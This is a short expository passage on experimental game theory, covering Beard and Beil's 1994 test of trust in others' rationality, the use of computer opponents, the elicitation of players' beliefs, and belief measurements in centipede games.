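Beard and Beil tested trust in others' rationality directly in *Do People Rely on the Self-Interested Maximization of Others?* (1994), using a simple two-player game in which players take turns and see earlier moves. Almost all players chose what was best for themselves when the best choice was clear. Yet people who seemed rational were often unwilling to rely on the other player to do the same. As in the ring games, players doubted others more than others' behaviour justified.

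An experimenter can remove this doubt by replacing the opponents with computers and telling participants that the computers carry out every round of elimination. A participant who still departs from the prediction either did not understand the instructions, did not believe them, or did not follow the elimination argument. Computer opponents also remove any reason for generosity, which might otherwise be mistaken for an error.

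Researchers can also ask players what they expect. Suppose a row player in the two-round game chooses B and says that column will play L with probability 0.6. Her choice fits her belief, because B is then the better reply. If she says 0.9, B is the worse reply, so she has either made a mistake or wants something other than her own payoff. We can't tell from her answer exactly how likely she thinks it is that column is rational, because she may expect an irrational column player to choose L some of the time.

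Experimenters have measured players' beliefs in centipede games, where ending the game early gives up a larger total payoff. Some players did not believe that their opponents were rational. Belief in rationality was more common in a version where the total payoff stayed the same, so players' confidence in each other's rationality can depend on the game.
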